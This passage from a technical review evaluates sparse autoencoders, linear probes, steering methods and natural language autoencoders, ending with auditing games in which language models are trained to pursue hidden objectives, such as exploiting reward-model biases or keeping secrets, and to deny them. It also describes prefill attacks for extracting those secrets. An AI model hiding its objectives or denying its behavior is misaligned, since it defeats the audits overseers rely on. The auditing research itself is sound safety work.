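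An average interpretability score also gives every latent equal weight, however much it contributes. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, measured each latent's share of the total activation on a token in hundreds of SAEs. The ten most frequently active latents together made up 7.8 percent of the activation in the median SAE and more than 30 percent in some. The latents with the largest shares were less interpretable than the rest and more often near-duplicates. A random sample of 1,000 latents from an SAE with 65,536 will miss all ten of the most frequent ones about 86 percent of the time, so they have little effect on the standard score. Zhang and Wang also found that activation is generally more concentrated in sparser SAEs, so weighting latents by activation might shrink the advantage that sparser SAEs have on a plain average.

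### Random SAEs

Chanin tested two damaged versions of a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 latents. One keeps the encoder but shuffles the output directions, so almost every latent has another latent's direction. The other has random weights and the same L0 as the original. The table gives averages over three runs of a shortened version of each test.

| Metric | Original | Shuffled directions | Random weights |
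|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Shuffling doesn't change the first three metrics because they use only the latents' activation values. Sae-probes, the most reliable metric in the audit, therefore can't detect that an SAE's output directions are wrong. Researchers who plan to edit a model with those directions need another test. All six scores are lower with random weights. The random SAE's interpretability score of 0.694 is about what a judge would get by always answering "no". Shuffling lowered the TPP score by 0.042, which could be chance because the original SAE's score had a standard deviation of 0.029 between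 runs. Chanin nevertheless counts TPP among the metrics that detect both kinds of damage.

The damaged SAEs had no chance to adapt. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used stronger controls, training most of an SAE while keeping one part at or near its random starting values. The researchers froze the output directions in one version, let them move but kept their cosine similarity with their starting values at 0.8 or higher in another, and froze the encoder's input directions in the third. The table gives averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

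| Version | FVU | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.148 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Output directions near their start | 0.215 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Output directions fixed | 0.430 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Encoder fixed | 0.525 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

According to the paper's summary, the controls match fully trained SAEs, scoring 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL. But those figures use the best control for each metric, and no single control does well on both. The control with fixed output directions comes close to the trained SAEs on probing but scores 0.17 lower on RAVEL. The control that stays near its initialization matches them on RAVEL but scores 0.13 lower on probing with five latents.

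The researchers' own significance tests also count against the claim that the controls generally match fully trained SAEs. They compared five controls with fully trained SAEs, for two SAE designs at three sites, which gives 30 comparisons on each measure. The fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 on reconstruction, in 21 on probing with one latent, and in 20 on RAVEL. With three seeds, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two methods are equal.

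Two of the controls are also less random than they sound. They restrict the output directions but train the encoder freely, and the encoder determines when a latent is active. Chanin's shuffled SAE shows that probing and automated interpretability depend only on when latents are active, so only the control with the fixed encoder tests what these metrics measure. That control did worse on probing, and only about 30 percent of its latents had an interpretability score above 0.7.

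The rule that output directions stay near their start also leaves them considerable freedom. Let *s* be a latent's starting direction and *u* any direction at right angles to it. The direction $0.8s + 0.6u$ satisfies the rule and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with *u*. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a latent can move a long way toward almost any concept. The researchers calculate that a given concept has almost no chance of having a similarity of 0.8 or more with any starting direction, but a latent doesn't need to be that close to a concept to be useful. They also tried a limit of 0.95, which caps the similarity with *u* at 0.31. The RAVEL score fell only to 0.681, which is harder to attribute to the directions' freedom to move.

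RAVEL has a further problem at other sites, where the controls score close to the trained SAEs because the trained SAEs hardly do better than no edit at all. Half of the score rewards leaving other facts alone, so an edit that changes nothing should score about 0.5. At layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B, fully trained BatchTopK SAEs scored 0.512 and the controls 0.491 to 0.509. On Llama 3 8B, one control failed completely, with an FVU of 1 and probing at chance, but still scored 0.485, against 0.527 for the trained SAE. At layer 12, where trained SAEs score 0.72, the version with fixed output directions falls well behind.

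The researchers describe their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves. They recommend training all three controls alongside any new design and measuring the gap between the design and the controls on each metric separately. A 0.02 improvement on probing over an older SAE is little evidence that a new SAE is better if one with random output directions scores within 0.03 of both.

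## Detection and steering against simpler methods

An SAE that beats every other SAE on a benchmark can still be worse than a simpler method at detecting a concept or steering a model, which means pushing its output toward a chosen concept. A probe trained on the model's raw activations can detect concepts, and prompting or fine-tuning can steer the model. These methods have no L0 or width to match, so a fair comparison gives each method the same labelled examples and about the same amount of tuning. It also accounts for how much access to the model each method needs and, for steering, how much the method damages the rest of the text.

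### Probes on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAE latents are better inputs for a probe than raw activations. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline appeared on the front page. These tasks are now used in sae-probes, the most reliable metric in Chanin's audit. The main experiments use Gemma 2 9B's layer 20 activation on the last token of each text. As in SAEBench's sparse probing, an SAE probe is a logistic regression on a few latents selected using the labels, here 16 or 128. The baselines are logistic regression and four other standard classifiers, all trained on the raw activations with the same labels.

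Kantamneni and colleagues scored each probe by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. They had six kinds of SAE probe (three widths and two numbers of latents), and the best of six can look good by luck. If six equally good probes have test scores with a standard deviation of 0.01, the highest will be about 0.013 above the average. To avoid this, they chose the best method for each task on validation data, first from the baselines alone and then from the baselines plus the SAE probes. They then compared the test AUC of the two choices.

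With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, an SAE probe had the best validation score, and so was selected, on 14 of the 113 tasks. Adding SAE probes to the candidates slightly lowered the average test AUC. An extra candidate can lower test AUC because it may get the best validation score by chance.

The researchers expected SAEs to help more when labels were scarce or poor, because a probe limited to a few meaningful latents should be less able to learn accidental patterns. They tested this in four harder settings.

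| Setting | What the researchers varied | Effect of using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | no average improvement |
| Imbalanced classes | 5 to 95 percent positive examples | no average improvement |
| Noisy labels | up to half of the training labels flipped | no average improvement |
| Shifted texts | 8 tasks with translated or otherwise altered test texts | often worse |

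With noisy labels or shifted texts, the validation data no longer resemble the test data, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. An SAE probe can fail when the test language changes. In one task, a latent detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 on French test sentences because it did not respond to the French translation.

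Researchers at Anthropic had earlier found a slight advantage for SAE probes on a single dataset. They had used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, and had given the baseline each activation dimension's highest value. The second choice makes a weak baseline, because single dimensions seldom mean anything on their own. When Kantamneni and colleagues pooled the latents this way, SAE probes beat a last-token baseline on 19.6 percent of datasets, up from 2.2 percent without pooling. They then added a baseline that learns which tokens to attend to:

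$$\text{score} = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s \cdot q}} .$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation on token *t*, and training learns the vectors *q* and *v*. Against these stronger baselines, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7 percent. The paper describes a sample of 60 datasets, but the three percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. The direction of the changes is informative, but the exact rates depend on a few datasets.

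One result does favor SAEs. In a well-known dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, a latent that responds to ungrammatical text did not match many labels that looked wrong. A majority vote of three language models differed from 25 percent of the labels. Logistic regression also exposed such errors, but the single latent was much more accurate on the sentences where the vote differed from the label. The two were about equally accurate over all sentences, so the latent must have been less accurate where the original labels were right. A single-latent probe uses the labels only to choose the latent, which limits how much it can learn from their mistakes.

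Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs released over about 14 months. Probes on newer designs performed slightly better under standard conditions, but the trend was not statistically significant. In a companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they conclude that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about. Progress at equal L0 could therefore bring little benefit to someone who needs a probe.

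### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a similar test on one safety task, detecting whether a user's request is harmful. They trained probes on harmful and harmless requests to Gemma 2 9B, adding jailbreaks (text designed to get past a model's refusals) to some of the harmful ones. The out-of-distribution test used requests from other sources and two jailbreaks absent from training. It also included harmless requests that look harmful, such as asking for synonyms of words in a dangerous instruction.

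An ordinary linear probe generalized better than sparse SAE probes, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on held-out requests of the same kind and 0.999 out of distribution. No single SAE latent could fit even the training set. Probes with about 20 latents fitted it and did well on similar requests, but were clearly worse than the linear probe out of distribution. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed about half of that gap.

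The SAE's reconstruction caused some of the problem. A linear probe trained on reconstructions scored 0.002 below one trained on the original activations when the test requests resembled the training data, but 0.048 below it out of distribution. If these are differences in AUC, like the other scores, the reconstruction probe ranked a harmless request above a harmful one in about 5 percent of out-of-distribution pairs, compared with 0.1 percent for the original probe.

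The linear probe in this comparison also benefited from the SAE. The researchers noticed a latent for question marks and realized that only the harmless requests contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before comparing the probes. Without the SAE, the linear probe might have learned these shortcuts and generalized less well. But finding such shortcuts may not require an SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues used a latent to discover that the AI-written texts in one dataset usually ended with a period, then reached the same conclusion by running an ordinary probe over general text and looking at what activated it.

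Smith and colleagues decided to give fundamental SAE research lower priority and explore other directions, including studying models deliberately trained to deceive. They kept SAEs as a tool, particularly for investigating unexplained behavior. They did not consider the probing experiment sufficient reason by itself, so they also based the decision on negative results from other groups and known flaws such as feature absorption. They became more optimistic about linear probes, which they think could already monitor for unsafe behavior with little compute.

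The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that sparse probing doesn't test how well an SAE decomposes activations. Even a perfect SAE might not give probes that generalize better, because harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that an SAE justified on practical grounds should help with practical tasks, and that a large gap suggests the SAE found the wrong concepts.

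Both points are reasonable. The result counts against using SAE latents to detect harmful requests when labelled examples are available, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the latents match the model's own concepts. Marks would consider the test fairer if people could read the latents' descriptions and exclude irrelevant latents. Kantamneni and colleagues tried a small version of this, using a language model to rank eight latents by relevance. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised AUC on shifted texts by 0.024 and 0.052 on two of three tasks, much less than the shift had lowered the probes' AUC.

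### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on both detection and steering. It took 500 concepts from the published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents and used 144 generated, labelled training examples for each, half of them positive. It tested the methods on two layers each of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

The simplest supervised method is difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activation on negative examples from the average on positive ones. The resulting direction can be used both to detect the concept and to steer toward it. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, also trains one direction for both tasks. LoRA fine-tunes the model through small additions to its weights, while LoReFT trains a small edit to its activations. The standard SAE version uses the latent whose description supplied the concept, and a second version uses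 the labelled examples to choose the latent that detects the concept best.

To measure steering, a language model gave each response scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (*c*), following the instruction (*i*) and being fluent (*f*). The overall score is their harmonic mean,

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f},$$

which is zero if any of the three is zero. A method therefore gets no credit for mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence if the text becomes gibberish. The table gives averages over the four layers.

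| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) | Wins against the standard SAE at steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 | 89.0% |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 | 82.5% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 | 81.8% |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| SAE, latent chosen by description | 0.695 | 0.165 | 50.0% |
| SAE, latent chosen with examples | 0.917 | 0.157 | 48.8% |
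| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 | 43.0% |

The standard SAE trails difference-in-means by 0.247 in detection, mostly because it uses none of the 144 labeled examples that difference-in-means uses. When it can use them to choose a latent, the gap falls to 0.025. But a classifier that only counts words does almost as well, at 0.914, so the data may make detection too easy for supervised methods. GPT-4o mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma wrote the ordinary negative ones, so a classifier could partly succeed by telling the two models' text apart. The test set also contains harder negatives written by GPT-4o mini, which reduce this advantage.

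Labelled examples did not improve SAE steering. A linear probe was nearly the best detector but steered worse than either SAE, so a direction that detects a concept evidently does not necessarily make the model write about it. Difference-in-means scored 45 percent higher than the SAE at steering but won only 59 percent of direct comparisons with it, a much less consistent advantage than prompting's.

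Prompting's overall lead comes from its results on the larger model. On Gemma 2 2B, prompting averaged 0.715 and LoReFT 0.712, but on the 9B model prompting averaged 1.074 and LoReFT 0.771. Full fine-tuning, which Wu and colleagues tried only on the smaller model and with only 20 concepts, averaged 0.676. Prompting also works on a model behind a paid service, while the steering methods require access to edit the model's activations and full fine-tuning requires access to change its weights.

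Side effects increase with steering strength. Wu and colleagues tested 14 strengths, chose the one with the best overall score on five instructions, and reported results on five others. This tunes each method for the same objective, but the size of the side effects can still differ between methods. So they also plotted the concept score against the instruction-following score as strength changed. Among the steering methods in that plot, ReFT-r1 had the highest concept score at every level of instruction-following, so its advantage did not come from larger side effects.

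### Better choices of latent

Wu and colleagues acknowledged that poor latent descriptions could explain some of the SAE's low scores. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) noted that researchers usually describe a latent by the text that activates it, but amplifying the latent can make the model produce quite different text. For example, one latent activated strongly on the word "primary", but amplifying it made the model repeat "school", as if the preceding word had been "primary".

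Arad and colleagues proposed an output score to find latents that are good for steering. They multiply a latent's output direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into token scores, which gives the 20 tokens the latent should promote. Next, they amplify the latent on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,". If the highest-ranked of those tokens has rank *r* and probability *p*, and the vocabulary has $|V|$ tokens, then

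$$S_{out} = P_{steered} - P_{original}, \qquad P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p .$$

Computing the score requires about one run of the model and no labelled examples. A repeat of the AxBench steering test on Gemma 2 9B used only latents with a score of at least 0.1. The other methods' results come from Wu and colleagues.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, in the original AxBench test | 0.191 | 0.140 |
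| SAE, repeated without filtering | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, high output scores only | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report that their filtering improves SAE steering by a factor of two to three. But their unfiltered results were already much better than the original ones, so some of the gain must come from other differences in the setup. Compared with their own unfiltered SAEs, filtering improved the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and only 1.2 at layer 31.

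The filter removes concepts as well as latents, so the SAE's average covers only the concepts whose latents passed, while the other methods' averages cover all 500. The remaining concepts may be easier to steer toward by any method. To correct for this, researchers would have to score every method on only those concepts. A user who wants a particular concept can't replace it with one that has a better latent, but the output score can still warn them in advance that its latent will probably fail.

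Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used human labels to produce new descriptions of latents. They took posts that users of 11 Stack Exchange forums had tagged with topics such as "baseball", and looked for latents that were active on posts with a given tag. For each forum, they excluded rare tags and latents with very low output scores, then kept the 50 best matches. Steering Gemma 2 9B with these latents came close to AxBench's result for LoRA, and matched it on several forums.

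But the LoRA result comes from AxBench's concepts, which are often more obscure than a forum's popular tags. Jørgensen and Hansen did rerun prompting on the new concepts, and its score also rose and stayed ahead of the SAE's. The change of concepts therefore explains some of the SAE's improvement, but probably not all of it, since the SAE nearly caught up with prompting on the concept score alone.

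They also tuned more, testing 20 strengths and choosing among them using about 15 responses per latent. Wu and colleagues had also chosen a strength for each latent in AxBench, using fewer strengths and responses, although the newer paper presents this as a departure from AxBench. LoRA might also have improved with the same concepts and extra tuning.

SAEs with high and low L0 steered about equally well in these experiments, and the output score helped only modestly. Another 2026 paper, *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, found that choosing the latents most correlated with a behavior is not the best way to steer. Latents that point in a similar direction to a probe for that behavior often worked about as well, so including them could improve the selection.

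These replies make a good case that AxBench underestimated SAEs, but none of them shows SAEs steering better than prompts. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with latents "controlled damage" and doubt that it is useful in deployed products. They think it is more useful for testing whether a latent's description is right. Prompting can't replace it for that purpose, because a successful prompt doesn't show what a latent does.

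### Discovering concepts without labels

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that these tests use SAEs for tasks they are poorly suited to. Probing and steering start with a concept the researcher already knows, and an SAE can add little once there are labelled examples of it. The SAE's reconstruction usually contains less information than the original activations, so a probe on the latents is at a disadvantage. SAEs should be more useful for questions such as "What makes people click on a headline?", where the researcher is trying to find the concept. Giving a probe and an SAE the same labels removes the SAE's main advantage, which is that it can propose concepts without labels.

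Their best evidence comes from earlier work on generating hypotheses. The researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of texts, selected latents that predicted an outcome such as clicks, and had a language model describe them. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, topic modeling, counting phrases, or directly describing the dimensions of the representations. Human raters also found its hypotheses more helpful. The comparison held the task and the check equal across methods, which is appropriate for discovery.

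An unreliable SAE latent does less harm when researchers use it to generate hypotheses than when they use it for detection. If a latent leads them to suspect that headlines about protests get more clicks, they can label headlines for protests directly and test the hypothesis without the SAE. A false hypothesis wastes some time, whereas a detector has to work on every new input.

The same argument doesn't apply to concepts that the SAE misses. In the toy data of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, three of four SAE designs found fewer than a tenth of the true directions. A latent can suggest a concept worth investigating, but researchers can't conclude that a model lacks a concept just because no latent represents it.

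Discovery can also be done without SAEs. In the exchange with Marks, one of the DeepMind researchers compared SAEs to clustering and other general methods for finding patterns in data. He thought SAEs could suggest hypotheses, but that it was unclear whether they do so better than methods that need less access to the model or no compute-intensive training first. The hypothesis-generation study answers this question for some text datasets, but not for finding hidden behaviors in models.

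Marks thinks most of the value of interpretability lies in cases where people know what they want to remove but have no examples that isolate it. For example, SCR uses biographies of male professors and female nurses, so no set of labels can separate profession from gender. A person could still read the descriptions of the latents and switch off the latents about gender, as Marks and others had done successfully in earlier work. Later, a simpler method, deleting gendered words from the text, was also found to work well. Marks concluded that the task was easier than he had thought, and he became less confident that his method would work on more complicated correlations. He still thinks interpretability could in principle solve this kind of problem when almost no other technique can. Another participant doubted that the problem would often arise in practice, since people could put the same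 effort into collecting better data.

### Ratios and probabilities in the poetry study

One discovery that Peng and colleagues cite comes from Anthropic researchers, who used a cross-layer transcoder to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. They found latents for possible rhyme words, such as "rabbit", already active on the line break before the second line. Replacing these latents with one for another word changed the second line's ending, but only when the researchers intervened at the line break. They concluded that the model plans its rhymes.

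*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) tests how far this result extends to small open models with public cross-layer transcoders. The main experiment uses poems that stop just before the final rhyme. At one token, Jacopin subtracts the output directions of latents for the expected rhyme and adds the output direction of a latent for a different rhyme, then measures the probability of the new word. The table gives the best result over eight steering strengths and all token positions. The ratio is the new word's probability with steering divided by its probability without steering.

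| Model | Latents in transcoder | New rhyme | Original probability | Steered probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 426,000 | -out | 0.000000048 | 0.482 | 9,974,880 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 524,000 | -ee | 0.0000011 | 0.853 | 806,260 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 16,000 per layer | -ation | 0.00000027 | 0.0091 | 33,860 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20,000 per layer | -teen | 0.000000029 | 0.0000045 | 157 |
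| Qwen3-1.7B | 20,000 per layer | -teen | 0.00000011 | 0.0000018 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20,000 per layer | -ation | 0.00000027 | 0.0000015 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20,000 per layer | -ation | 0.00000021 | 0.00000082 | 3.8 |

The ratios vary by a factor of more than a million, but only the first two rows describe an effect readers would notice in the text. Even with a ratio of 157, the new word would appear only about once in 220,000 samples. The ratio of 3.8 is the best result from at least 160 combinations of strength and position.

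Ratios can even reverse a ranking. Gemma's ratio is 12 times Llama's, but after steering the new word is much more likely in Llama. Llama could not have matched Gemma's ratio even if steering had made the word certain, because a ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the original probability. Jacopin therefore recommends reporting the original probability, the steered probability and the effect on the text the model writes.

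Jacopin concludes that the size of the effect depends on the transcoder and not on the model. The table can't establish this, because the transcoders for Gemma and Llama came from one developer and those for the Qwen models came from another. The fairest comparison is between the two transcoders tested on Qwen3-0.6B with the same "-ation" rhyme, where the ratios are 33,860 and 5.4. Jacopin got the first ratio by adding the latent closest to the specific target word. With the top latent for the rhyme group, the same transcoder's ratio was 3.5, slightly below the other's. Most of the apparent difference between the transcoders could therefore come from the choice of latent.

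Random controls also show why a ratio needs to be read alongside the underlying probabilities. Adding random latents or directions often raised the probability of common target words by a factor of 10 to 200, but the resulting probability never exceeded 0.00007. The effects on Gemma and Llama are far larger than those of random steering. If a ratio of 157 were reported without any probabilities, it would be hard to distinguish from the effect of random steering.

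The effective position also differed from the one in Claude. In six of the seven rows, steering worked best at the last token before the rhyme, and in the other, one token earlier. Steering at the line break had no effect on the rhyme. To give the models something to plan, Jacopin also had them write the entire last line after steering at the preceding line break. In Gemma, the added word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme at the end did not follow it. This would have counted as a success if only the next token had been measured.

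To check whether unsuitable latents were the cause, Jacopin replaced Gemma's whole activation at the line break, at every layer, with one from a poem that had a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could be due to chance. These results suggest that small models choose the rhyme only when they reach it, but they don't refute the finding about Claude, which is a much larger model.

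A comparison of transcoder types in the same study depended just as strongly on how Jacopin ranked the latents. When Jacopin used a rule to choose five latents, a per-layer transcoder for Llama raised the new word's probability by 0.986, while the cross-layer transcoder raised it by less than 0.000001. The rule scored each cross-layer latent only on what it writes to its own layer. When Jacopin included all the layers each latent writes to, the cross-layer transcoder's effect rose to between 0.87 and 0.92. On Gemma, the rule failed for both types, even though latents Jacopin chose by hand had raised the new word's probability to 0.457.

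## Auditing tests of safety usefulness

Someone checking a new model for hidden behavior usually doesn't know what is wrong with it, or whether anything is. Auditing tests are closer to this situation than detection and steering tests are. In an auditing test, one group trains a model to have a hidden behavior and to deny it, and investigators who don't know the behavior try to find it, with or without a given tool.

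The difference in success between investigators with and without the tool measures its value only if both groups have the same skill, the same time or number of calls to the model, the same access to its weights and training data, and the same hints about what to look for. A difference in any of these can affect success more than the tool does.

An audit can support three claims, which form a ladder because each one needs more evidence than the one before.

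| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The tool works at all | The same investigator does better with the tool, and the tool doesn't produce the answer when applied to a model without the behavior |
| The tool adds to cheaper methods | Investigators with the tool beat investigators who put equal effort into the best methods that need less access |
| The tool would work on behavior nobody planted | The result holds for several ways of planting behavior, and for real cases that other evidence confirms |

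### A model with a hidden objective

The best-known auditing game comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. Their model's hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, which automatically rate a language model's responses during training. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, the model was first trained on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal this.

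*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026), a paper on a later benchmark, notes that three of the four human teams found the objective. The winning teams had the model's weights and training data, while the losing team could only send it prompts. SAEs were among the winners' tools, but comparing the teams can't show how much SAEs contributed, because the winners also had the training data. The teams also differed in skill, and the same people couldn't play again once they knew the answer.

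Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* avoids this problem by replacing the human teams with language-model agents, which can start from the same state any number of times. A single agent won 13 percent of the time. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised this to 42 percent. If four independent agents each had a 13 percent chance of winning, at least one would win 43 percent of the time, so a tool that triples the success rate may help no more than a few extra attempts would. Anthropic also developed the agents on the same game, which may have inflated both figures.

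Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were both key to winning. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, and failed with one whose training data left out the invented documents. The SAE may therefore have worked mainly as a complicated way to search for those documents. This shows that SAEs can work in this game, but it is weak evidence that they add anything to simpler methods, because anyone who has the right data to train the SAE can also search it directly.

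### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted a tool that could find the objective without the training data. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) resembles an SAE with a written description in place of the latents. One language model, the verbalizer, receives an activation *h* and writes a description *z*. A second, the reconstructor *R*, tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Training minimizes

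$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h - R(z)\|_2^2 ,$$

with reinforcement learning for the verbalizer, because gradients can't pass through sampled text. The NLAs reached an FVU of 0.2 to 0.4. Nothing in this loss requires the description to be readable or true. The researchers keep it readable by first training the verbalizer on text summaries and then penalizing large departures from its earlier behavior.

The researchers trained an NLA and an SAE only on generic text, placed them at the same layer, and used the same agent as the investigator. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports that without access to the model's training data, agents with the NLA won 12 to 15 percent of the time. Agents without the NLA won less than 3 percent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and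 then found descriptions that mentioned known biases of reward models.

This comparison matches more of the relevant quantities than the human game did, and it supports the claim that NLAs add to both conversation and SAEs when the training data are missing. But the investigators still had a hint, because the researchers chose the layer based on earlier work that had located a latent for reward-model bias there. NLAs at a later layer identified individual biases but never the idea that connected them. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to read.

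The benefit also depended on the data the agents could search. NLAs helped agents that had no training data and agents that had all of it, but not agents that had only the pretraining text, which contained the invented documents. Those agents often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. They even did better than agents with the full training data, who tended to assume the problem came from later training and searched there. Equal access to data is therefore not enough to specify a fair comparison, since the NLA's apparent value depends on which data both sides have.

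Better reconstruction does not guarantee a better auditing tool either. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B and tested them repeatedly during 500 training steps. Every test score rose sharply in the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less useful for identifying a book's historical period or the method behind a mathematical answer. A description can reduce reconstruction error by repeating the text that produced the activation, which gives an auditor no new information. An auditor who chooses between two NLAs by their reconstruction error (FVU) could therefore pick the less useful one.

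Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether NLAs reveal things a model has picked up but can't report, such as a writer's native language. Qwen3-8B was more accurate when it read the NLA's descriptions than when it read the original text, for almost all of 32 ways of asking. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was far more accurate than Qwen from the text alone. In a real audit, NLAs would have to beat the cheaper method of having a strong model read the transcript. Bazzani and Mossing cite a study in which several activation-based methods, including NLAs, did no better than a transcript-only baseline at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behavior.

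NLAs also make false statements, such as quoting phrases that were never in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes are more reliable than details, and that claims repeated across neighboring tokens are more often true. Nobody can check statements about the model's reasoning the way they checked these statements about the text. Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, so describing every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical.

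### Secrets the investigator knows to look for

Some tests make the search easier by telling the investigator what kind of thing is hidden. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) trains three families of models. The Taboo models give hints about a secret word but never write it. The Side Constraint model follows an encoded instruction in its prompt without revealing it. The User Gender models answer as if they know the user's gender but deny knowing it. A small language model acts as the auditor. It is told what kind of secret to look for, reads one exchange with the model and the output of one tool, and guesses the secret.

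The tools that read activations were SAEs and two methods that turn an activation into a list of likely words. When the model's replies contained indirect clues, these tools raised the auditor's success in most settings. As a control, the researchers took the same kind of information from the original model, before it learned the secret. This gave no improvement, except a small one for the Side Constraint model, whose original version could already decode some of the instructions. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the tools work at all.

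It gives evidence against the second claim. When the auditor asked for the secret directly, the most effective methods used no activations. In a prefill attack, the auditor writes the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. Prefill methods succeeded more than 90 percent of the time on the Side Constraint and User Gender models. SAEs and the other activation methods also improved on the plain exchange, but by less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, and its activations may then not contain the secret. On the Taboo models, nearly every method failed.

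The first draft of the study reported a more favorable result for interpretability on Taboo. The Taboo models in that draft were trained only on data related to the secret, and their activations were biased toward it even in unrelated contexts. Cywiński and colleagues then added ten times as much ordinary chat data and found that the advantage had been unrealistic. How researchers plant a secret can therefore determine whether an activation-based tool appears to work.

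*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) tests another way to describe activations in words. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations inserted into its input. It was trained on about a million examples, including predictions of nearby words and questions about hidden instructions, but on no activations from models with planted secrets. The oracle scored 59 percent on the Side Constraint task, against 52 percent for the best earlier activation-based method, and 21 percent on Taboo, against 4 percent. It matched or beat the best prefill-type method on two of the three secret-keeping tasks.

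The investigators in this comparison differed in capability. The earlier tools passed their output to an auditor with 8 billion parameters on the Side Constraint task and 4 billion on the others. The oracles, adapted from models with 70 billion and 9 billion parameters, answer the question themselves. Some of the oracles' lead could come from having a larger model interpret the evidence. A fairer baseline would give the earlier tools' output to an auditor the same size as the oracle.

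Specialized training may not be a safe way to improve an activation oracle for auditing. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* reports that training an oracle on activations from models with hidden information can leave it with blind spots for particular concepts.

### AuditBench

A test on one or a few models can't show whether a tool is useful in general. *AuditBench* therefore contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, with 14 hidden behaviors each planted in four ways. The behaviors include inventing citations, favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and praising only users who work at Anthropic. Half of the models learned their behavior from example conversations and half from documents describing it. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained each model not to confess, using either examples of good concealment alone or KTO, a stronger method that also penalizes confessions.

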